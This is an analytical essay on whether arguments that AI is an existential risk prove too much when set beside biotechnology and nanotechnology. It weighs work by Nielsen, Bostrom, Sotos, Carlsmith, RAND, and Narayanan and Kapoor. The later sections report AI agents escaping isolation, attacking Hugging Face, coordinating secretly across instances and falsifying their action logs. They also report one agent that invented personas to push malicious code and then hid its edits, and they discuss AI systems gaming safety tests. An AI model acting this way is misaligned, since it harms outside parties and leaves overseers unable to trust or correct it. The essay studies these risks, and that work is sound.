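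Nielsen anticipates the generality objection and largely accepts it. He imagines a sceptic saying that Nielsen's real concern is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, and answers, "This is correct." AI matters because it might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would otherwise take centuries to discover, or never discover. This is the "catastrophic tools" argument from Grace and Young's list, so it depends on the case that engineered pandemics, mirror bacteria or some other technology could be catastrophic.

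Readers of a reposted copy of the talk defended alignment. One suggested that developers could align a superintelligence to a rule against creating technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often foreseen such dangers early, as they did with mirror life, and a superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing them. The rule might work for systems that have it, but Nielsen is worried about systems that don't, and it would help with those only if the well-behaved systems could also restrain them.

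The same reader raised a stronger objection, that AI might kill everyone without any recipe for ruin. If robots not very different from today's ran most of the world's infrastructure, and the systems controlling them acted together, they could cut people off from the things they need to live. That would take a vast number of machines, unlike a cheap weapon that a cult could build. It would also happen only if the systems had goals that led them to do it, so if this danger is realistic, alignment addresses its cause directly. Nielsen has good reasons for thinking that alignment wouldn't be sufficient, but they don't show that it is a secondary problem.

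### The historical record

Humans have become far more powerful over the past ten thousand years without going extinct. A critic can cite this record against any general argument that power leads to extinction.

The post *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues for concern about AI without making claims about agents or goals. Every powerful system people have built so far, from courts of law to Google's search engine, would stop working without the people inside it. AI may lead to powerful systems that don't need people as parts. Engineers could then improve every part of these systems by trial and error, as they have improved aeroplanes and plumbing, so human power would grow quickly. Growing power has increased existential risk over the past few millennia, so the post concludes that the growth from AI will probably increase it again.

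One reader replied that the appeal to history is circular. He argued that technology had not created any existential risk until about 1945, and that Michael Faraday's discoveries about electricity made an existential catastrophe more likely only in that they eventually led to things like AI. Only people who already believe that AI is an existential risk would count that against Faraday, so his example can't persuade anyone else. The reader also thought most inventions reduce the risk, since they give people more ways to cope with disasters such as a meteor impact.

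The defence was that nobody can ever point to a past existential catastrophe, because nobody would have survived it. Biological weapons have never caused one, yet people have good reason to fear them. On this view, the danger comes from combining powerful technology with poor human coordination, and today's high existential risk shows where that combination leads.

The reader is right about the trend. The post leaves AI out of its history to avoid arguing in a circle, so the rise in risk has to come from other technologies, chiefly nuclear and biological weapons. That makes the trend much shorter than ten thousand years. For nearly all of that time, human power grew without creating any technology that could have ended humanity, and then the danger appeared within a few decades. Anyone who doubts that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be existential will see no upward trend.

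A better reply for the defender is that the power of today's technologies may differ in kind from that of earlier ones. No Bronze Age army could have reached every continent, and no steam engine could copy itself, so humanity's survival of bronze and steam is poor evidence about whether it would survive a mirror bacterium. This seems right, but the defender is now relying on what a particular technology could do rather than on a general connection between power and risk.

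The safe record is also less reassuring than it looks, because only survivors can observe it. If a hundred planets each developed a dangerous technology and it destroyed ninety of them, the people on the other ten would still look back on a history without an existential catastrophe.

Even without that problem, the record since the invention of nuclear weapons is too short to rule out a high risk. If the chance of extinction had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, humanity would have had a 44 per cent chance of lasting until 2026. If it had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 92 per cent. Survival is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is only weak evidence that the risk was low.

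The point about survivors helps a defender less when the disaster is smaller. A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent to remember it, so the absence of any such catastrophe is evidence that past inventions weren't black balls by Bostrom's definition. People would also notice if another society destroyed itself. Bostrom knows of no civilisation that was destroyed by its own inventions, though he mentions local populations, such as the people of Easter Island, who may have contributed to their own collapse by cutting down their forests. European ships and weapons devastated the peoples of the Americas, but those peoples hadn't invented them.

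Bostrom's claim that we have "just been lucky" is most plausible for nuclear weapons. He cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was always very low. Both views concern the behaviour of two governments and their weapons, so we can't infer from either how dangerous the next invention will be.

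### Do people who accept the argument rate the technologies alike?

People who accept the power argument give quite different risk estimates for different extremely powerful technologies. If power and uncertain control were all that mattered, they would have no reason to fear one such technology more than another.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks how likely each of several dangers was to cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, 5 per cent for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, and 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic. The survey was informal, and people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

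In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that isn't aligned with human values and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These estimates include a permanent collapse that some people survive. His table no longer listed nanotechnology separately.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with a larger and more varied group of 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The participants argued with one another before giving final answers, and the institute published the results in 2023. The median expert on each subject put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent from AI and 1 per cent from engineered pathogens. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

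These figures are dated, and even the newest come from people who had not yet seen ChatGPT. The three exercises also asked different questions of different people, so comparing numbers across them means little. Comparing the technologies within each exercise is more useful. Ord and the tournament's experts rated AI about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and the superforecasters rated it 38 times as dangerous. The conference participants rated AI and nanotechnology equally dangerous in 2008, when people still discussed molecular manufacturing as a serious prospect.

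The power argument allows for such differences, but the forecasters can't have derived their numbers from it. They must have relied on other beliefs about how fast each technology was advancing, how it might kill people and who could stop it.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, shows how much those other beliefs matter. He states the general case very broadly, arguing that as people understand the world better, individuals and small groups gain more power to damage it. His possible recipes for ruin include simple nuclear weapons, antimatter bombs, engineered pathogens and self-copying machines. He thinks something like grey goo has already happened twice, when life began and when living things filled the atmosphere with oxygen. He also quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who concluded that "for progress there is no cure" because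 useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them.

Yet Nielsen says he would probably set the whole concern aside and leave it to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. People have done surprisingly well at solving the problems technology creates, and he expects them to struggle only if AI makes those problems arrive much faster.

He also admits how much of the argument rests on intuition. In his experience, people who worry about existential risk tend to believe instinctively that someone will eventually discover a recipe for ruin, and people who don't worry tend not to. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of the power hidden in the physical world. He may be right, but an economist could answer that physicists have a poor sense of how societies adapt, and neither would have given the other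 a reason to change their mind.

### The cost of this answer

Accepting the conclusion for every powerful technology answers the charge of proving too much, but it also makes the conclusion much less useful.

A defender who takes this view can recommend caution in general, but not a halt to technological progress. Bostrom thinks a complete halt would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate permanently, and the economist Robin Hanson has warned that fear of change could bring one about. So people have to choose which technologies to restrict, and an argument that applies equally to all of them can't help with the choice. It also gives no one a reason to work on AI before engineered pandemics, or to spend more on either than on a technology nobody has thought of yet.

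Bostrom's practical suggestions are sensible, but they depend on knowing where the bottleneck is, and that knowledge is what is missing. A bomb needs enriched uranium, so he would discourage research on enriching it with lasers, a cheaper and smaller process that would make it easier for more countries to build bombs. Someone who wants to build a virus needs DNA, so he would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, and laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

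Neither suggestion carries over to AI. People can copy a trained model, unlike uranium, and send the copy abroad. A model that is itself an agent may also have its own reasons to get past the restrictions. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up many kinds of defensive technology, but he argues that AI needs separate treatment.

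## Is AI different because of what it can do?

Anyone who agrees with Buterin that AI needs separate treatment has to say what sets it apart. Three common answers are that AI can do many different kinds of work, speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, and speed up AI research itself. Citing one of these capabilities answers the generality objection only if biotechnology and nanotechnology lack it and it makes extinction more likely.

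### Generality across tasks

Improving a gene-editing tool can make it change DNA more precisely, but it won't enable the tool to write a persuasive letter or break into a bank's computers. A single AI model can attempt both and also answer questions about virology. Molecular nanotechnology comes closer to this generality, because Drexler expected assemblers to build almost anything. But people would still have had to decide what to build and design it.

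AI's generality adds to the risk of extinction only if killing everyone takes many kinds of work, as a 2025 RAND study suggests it does. Generality isn't dangerous in itself, since electricity is useful for almost everything and doesn't threaten extinction.

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate, not whether it would try.

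They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. They considered pathogens a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI system would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than the same mass of carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the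 whole Earth uninhabitable.

According to Vermeer's article, none of this could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people, so that it could finish the job after society collapsed

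The list shows why generality matters. A pathogen that fails to reach an island can't try another method, but an AI system with all four items could. A doomsday cult might manage the first three, but its members would be dying along with everyone else when the remaining survivors had to be found. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. But general ability isn't enough, because an AI system might be brilliant at every kind of office work and have neither the objective nor the chemical plants.

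The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a future AI system would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. It also argued that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. The organisation added that an AI system could kill everyone at its own pace once it had taken control.

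The reply is right that RAND's question was narrow. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The Dutch example is less helpful, because Germany had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting. To take permanent control, an AI system would need comparable force, with nobody left who could reverse its victory. One reader complained that the reply gave no concrete example of another method. Without one, saying that a superintelligence would think of something is hard to distinguish from saying that future biotechnology will produce something.

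### The catastrophic tools argument

The weapons in RAND's study all come from other technologies, and people could use any of them. This leads to AI's second capability, which is making other dangerous technologies arrive sooner and spread more widely.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* gives three premises for the conclusion that AI is an existential risk: some other technologies would endanger humanity if people developed them, AI will markedly speed up their development, and AI will markedly widen access to them.

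This could happen in several ways. Engineered plagues or molecular nanotechnology might arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare. AI might discover something like Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb, which would let a small group destroy a great deal without giving anyone else a defence. Or it might make powerful technologies so common that a catastrophic accident becomes more likely.

AI Impacts also describes a more distinctive version of the argument, about unpopular projects. Large projects have always needed the labour of many people. This has held back anyone who wanted to destroy humanity, because most people would refuse to help and some would try to stop them. If AI does the work, a few people could carry out a project that once needed thousands. AI Impacts itself objects that the argument identifies an effect but doesn't establish how strong it is.

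Molecular nanotechnology would share many of these capabilities. The owner of a nanofactory could make weapons without a workforce, and could also make cheap centrifuges or better computers. Biotechnology shares fewer of them, since it mainly speeds up medicine, farming and more biotechnology. But printing and computers also sped up technological progress, and AI Impacts points out that many technologies do this and that it isn't clear AI is worse than the others. AI may speed up progress far more, but that is a difference of degree, so the argument needs an estimate of how much more.

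A bigger problem is that this argument bases AI's danger on the same technologies that critics cite in the generality objection. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, a blog post, explicitly argues that if you think nuclear weapons, bioweapons or climate change are existential risks, you should think advanced AI is one too. It reasons that human intelligence produced those dangers, so a vast and rapid increase in intelligence should produce more of them, faster.

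The strength of that inference depends on how likely its "if" clause is to be true. Suppose AI triples the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. If the chance would otherwise have been 1 per cent, AI adds two percentage points, which is a very good reason to worry. If it would have been one in 100,000, AI adds two in 100,000, and if no pathogen could cause such a catastrophe, AI adds nothing.

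A defender can still make the argument consistently by accepting that some biotechnology is dangerous enough to be an existential risk, as the warning about mirror bacteria suggests. They might also say that AI will discover dangers nobody has listed, so dismissing pathogens and replicators one by one doesn't dismiss every danger. That is possible, but the possibility of a danger nobody can describe isn't evidence of how likely it is, and the defender is back to saying that something sufficiently powerful may turn up.

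AI would speed up defences too. The "bone-simple" post accepts that its case would be undermined if AI helped defenders more than attackers, and says only that nobody can be confident it will.

### Sotos's case that superintelligence hardly matters

The physician John Sotos went much further in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He argued that if AI can harm people only by using other dangerous things, people should worry about those things and mostly ignore superintelligence.

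He distinguishes a "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and computer networks. A superintelligence connected to nothing could do no harm. Stalin, who was not superintelligent, killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he couldn't have done so in Switzerland. An asteroid or the smallpox virus can kill people without any intelligence. People already control some peripheral systems that could end civilisation, so a superintelligence would just be one more user of them.

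Part of this is true by definition. Sotos counts words as a peripheral system, so any way of affecting the world would qualify. The Stalin example also supports a different conclusion, because Stalin gained control of the security apparatus by outmanoeuvring his rivals. If a superintelligence would be better than people at acquiring peripheral systems, then its intelligence matters even though it acts through them. Sotos's partial answer is that physical things take time. A superintelligence whose plan required seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox would have to wait for someone to make them, and people might stop it in the meantime.

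He then tried to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add. Suppose N people or other actors can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, civilisation survives one year with probability (1 − P)^N, and survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime:

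median lifetime in years = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

In his main example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. Civilisation's median lifetime is then 231 years, and one more such actor, human or machine, shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. So a newcomer makes less difference when more people can already end civilisation.

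The formula is correct, but the reassuring result comes from giving the superintelligence the same one-in-a-million chance as a biologist. Sotos also considers a "massively more murderous" AI system with a 5 per cent chance each year. He observes that this would be equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation, but doesn't calculate the effect on his 231 years, which would fall to about 13. Over 20 years, the 3,000 biologists alone have about a 6 per cent chance of ending civilisation. Adding this AI system raises the chance to about 66 per cent.

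His conclusion therefore holds only if AI resembles one more person or a very large number of people already have the capability. He argues for the latter. About 180,000 people wrote at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median lifetime would be 3.8 years. Adding the murderous AI system would reduce it only to about 3 years.

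But writing five articles about genetic techniques is no evidence that someone can end civilisation, and nobody has shown that even one person can. If all 180,000 had had that ability and that yearly chance since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until October 2026, so its survival is evidence against the assumption that they did. The fact that only survivors can look back weakens this evidence less than it would if Sotos counted only extinction, because he also counts a collapse of civilisation, which some people could survive.

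Sotos also argues that if biologists had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point to the risk. That is correct, but it makes AI unimportant only while biotechnology remains extremely dangerous. Sotos wants governments to reduce that danger, and if they succeed, AI could add more to the risk.

Sotos thinks the most urgent danger is what he calls a "savant", a program that greatly exceeds human ability in one or a few areas, such as predicting how proteins fold. Such programs could help many more people design a pathogen, which would raise N in his formula. Doubling N halves the median from 231 years to about 116, whereas adding one actor with ordinary human odds shortens it by only 28 days. So if his assumptions are right, AI matters far more as a tool that makes many people dangerous than as one more such actor.

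He expects defenders to lose the resulting race because a microbe can spread before anyone has a countermeasure, medicines have to be safe in a way that weapons don't, and defenders have to prepare for every method an attacker might choose. These points are strongest for drugs and vaccines. But protective equipment like that recommended by Snyder-Beattie would work against airborne microbes that nobody had identified yet.

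### How much AI helps with biology

Researchers can test part of the catastrophic tools argument by giving people AI and watching what they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind today's chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

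The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no technical help from staff. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles, which together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.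 They did best at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

AI helped much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices who could use AI outscored the experts on several tests of biological knowledge and planning. The novices often scored lower than the AI models did alone, which suggests that their involvement made the results worse.

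The difference between the two studies may come from tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing a task rather than reading about it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work, though making an explosive takes different skills from producing a virus.

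The Hong trial used models from mid-2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer models built for biology make significantly fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Their trial also tested only novices. AI may help experts more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Experts also matter more for extinction, because a government laboratory might try to design a pathogen that reaches everyone, while a novice who struggles to grow cells won't design one.

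These findings concern how many people can use dangerous biology and how quickly. They don't show that such a pathogen is possible, so the catastrophic tools argument still relies on biologists for the claim that the worst outcome could happen.

### AI research by AI

The third capability, speeding up AI research, is the hardest to find in other technologies. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better AI systems, which can then do the next round of research better. Writers call this recursive self-improvement.

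Sotos thought biology had a more convincing version of the intelligence explosion. In directed evolution, a laboratory produces many variants of a microbe or enzyme, keeps the best and repeats the process. Frances Arnold shared a Nobel Prize for such work in 2018. Sotos wrote that this method offered a practical way to make dangerous microbes, whereas nobody knew how to engineer an explosion of machine intelligence.

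Directed evolution improves a microbe over repeated rounds, but a deadlier virus doesn't make the laboratory any better at planning the next experiment. Nanofactories would have a similar limit. If each factory made two more, production would increase very quickly, but every copy would have the same design until an engineer improved it. Biotechnology could in principle produce more intelligent biologists through genetic enhancement, but each generation would take about twenty years to grow up.

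Evidence that AI contributes to AI research has become stronger since Sotos wrote. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. The essay also cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, so AI has done some original work as well as routine programming.

Writing code is only part of research, though, and the parts AI can't do limit how much it can speed up the whole. If AI did four-fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go five times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if better AI shortens the next step by more than the growing difficulty of research lengthens it. If AI's ability at research doubles in the first year and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings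 take about four and a half years. If each takes 20 per cent more time, they take about 26 years. Both cases are recursive self-improvement, and we can't distinguish them using current figures on who writes the code.

If progress does accelerate, that strengthens step (2) of the power argument in a way that has no parallel in biotechnology. It also weakens the hope of control in step (3), because the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA only after years of safe experiments, and rapid progress in AI might not allow time for that. It does not affect step (1), because a system that improves very quickly still needs a way to end humanity.

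### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI belongs in a class of its own. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant.

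Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms' adoption of the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades because organisations change slowly. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also stresses the gap between models and useful products. This resembles the gap between test scores and laboratory success in biology.

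"AI as Normal Technology" argues that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. It holds that humans are powerful because of their technology, which includes AI, and that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who are using AI. If this is right, rising test scores are little evidence of whether AI can end humanity, because people decide how much power to give it.

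*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the comparison with people using AI is true "by construction", since any improvement in AI also improves the team. The comparison can therefore hold even when the human adds nothing, as happened in chess. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer, but by about 2013 the human was contributing nothing. The paper accepts that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but notes that they hire clever people. It also argues that every earlier technology complemented thought while AI imitates it, and that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI.

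The same reply objects that the argument from history proves too much. If AI must be normal because earlier predictions of a sharp break with the past were wrong, then nothing could ever be a bigger change than the ones before it. This is a fair objection to relying on history alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain what slows adoption, but their explanation covers some dangers better than others.

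The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies well to RAND's requirement that an AI system control physical systems. Operators of chemical plants and power stations won't hand over control quickly, and regulators can slow them further. But the argument doesn't apply well to a small group that wants to use AI to design a pathogen, because the group doesn't have to wait for law firms and hospitals to adopt it. Nor does it apply well to AI research, because the companies that develop the models can use them immediately, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

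Other critics focus on where AI is heading. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says its biggest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. It expects this to begin within two to ten years and to overturn claims about what AI can't do. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to automate many kinds of work, including most decisions made by a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what would be normal about that. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) considers AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

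Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled it out. The danger from mirror bacteria is speculative in the same way, since the bacteria might starve, and the US government prohibited their creation anyway. That ban sacrificed little, and restricting AI would sacrifice far more, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first. But gathering that evidence may itself involve building dangerous AI, whereas measuring the asteroid's path could not make it hit the Earth.

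## Is AI different because it may resist control?

The usual reason for thinking that AI is harder to control than a pathogen or a self-copying machine is that an AI agent might adapt to attempts to stop it. If it has a goal, it can take people's countermeasures into account when it chooses what to do next, whereas a pathogen or a self-copying machine has no plan to adjust.

### Carlsmith's argument

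Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built an argument on this difference while he worked at Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, and he assesses each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems will also make plans, and they will understand what they could do with power over people.
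2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
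6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. An AI system trying to finish a research project could do more research with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. It might therefore try to acquire computers and stay switched on without caring about either for its own sake.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises being true at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. He gave the first premise about 65 per cent, so his original estimate implies about an 8 per cent chance for the other five together.

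Carlsmith's argument avoids a weakness of the power argument, in which "sufficiently powerful" can simply mean "able to end humanity". His first premise describes abilities that researchers could recognise without knowing whether a system could end humanity, and he admits that some systems with those abilities might not be very threatening. He makes the step from ability to catastrophe explicit in premises (4) and (5), where a sceptic can dispute it.

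He contrasts the danger with failures of ordinary technology. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, he writes, the damage "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to frustrate the people cleaning it up, as an agent that wanted power would.

Critics usually compare AI with things that multiply, which are harder cases for Carlsmith than planes and power stations. In a footnote, he says that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer analogies to AI but lack the relevant agency and intelligence. He says that creating biological agents more intelligent than ourselves would also be "playing with fire", so he distinguishes agents from everything else, whatever the agents are made of.

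### Resistance without a plan

Bacteria already defeat attempts to control them. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a patient, but a few may carry a mutation that protects them. Their descendants then take over, and the drug stops working. This happens even though the mutations are random and no bacterium plans anything.

Organisms can even evolve to evade a safety test. Carlsmith quotes an account of the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from copying themselves too quickly. Ofria's program tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria varied the environment to make it harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

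An AI that can plan could resist control in ways that evolving organisms can't, even if a critic is right that resistance itself is nothing new. At each step, evolution favours only changes that help an organism, or at least don't hurt it much, whereas a planner can accept a loss now for a gain later. For example, an AI system might behave well through months of testing because it expects more freedom afterwards.

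Safety tests would be much less informative if a faulty AI system could recognise them and behave well during them. Suppose a faulty product fails each safety test half the time. It has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent tests, so ten passes are good evidence that a product is sound. But a faulty AI system that recognises every test can pass all ten, and the testers learn nothing from its passes. Carlsmith expects companies to avoid visibly unreliable AI systems, just as people wouldn't fly if planes kept crashing, but he worries about systems that behave well enough to look worth using.

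Using several safeguards at once is also less effective against an AI that can plan. Doctors treat tuberculosis with a combination of drugs because a bacterium that resists one of them probably doesn't resist the rest. If one bacterium in a million resists any given one of three drugs, and the mutations are independent, only one in 10^18 resists all three. An AI agent's chances of getting past each safeguard may not be independent, because an agent that can get past one might deliberately look for a way past the others.

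Other dangerous technologies have owners who can plan. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned it. A critic could argue that such a government can already use a pathogen with all the cunning that people fear in AI. But the people in that government needed food, feared for their families and could be deterred, and a misaligned AI system might have none of these reasons for restraint.

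### What AI agents did in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, the idea that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes in the real world was mostly theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

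OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

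The agents already had a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer, and most of the attack seems to have been aimed at learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Some of what the agents did resembles the behaviour Carlsmith feared. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators relied on the same records.

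Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem in its own work. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

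In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

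These incidents show that AI agents can take dangerous actions nobody asked for and hide what they are doing, but none of the agents resisted being shut down. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, and OpenAI began stopping its runs on the day its security monitoring flagged the activity. That was about eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, but people were partly responsible for the delay. One of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of unauthorised communication in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant it was.

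Cotra (2026), one of the researchers who investigated the attack, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. The security writer Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

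The commenter's explanation is probably right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Carlsmith's argument requires only an agent that finds power useful for some other goal, not one that hates people or wants power for its own sake. How long that goal lasts does matter, because an agent that wants to pass a test has no further use for power once the test is over. Permanent control of humanity would require a much longer-lasting goal, or a succession of systems with compatible goals.

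### Why the incidents don't show that control is impossible

Both organisations had removed protections to find out what the models could do. AISI had switched off filters designed to prevent misuse and given the agents open access to the internet, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe its task had no legitimate solution, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI still can't say to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional.

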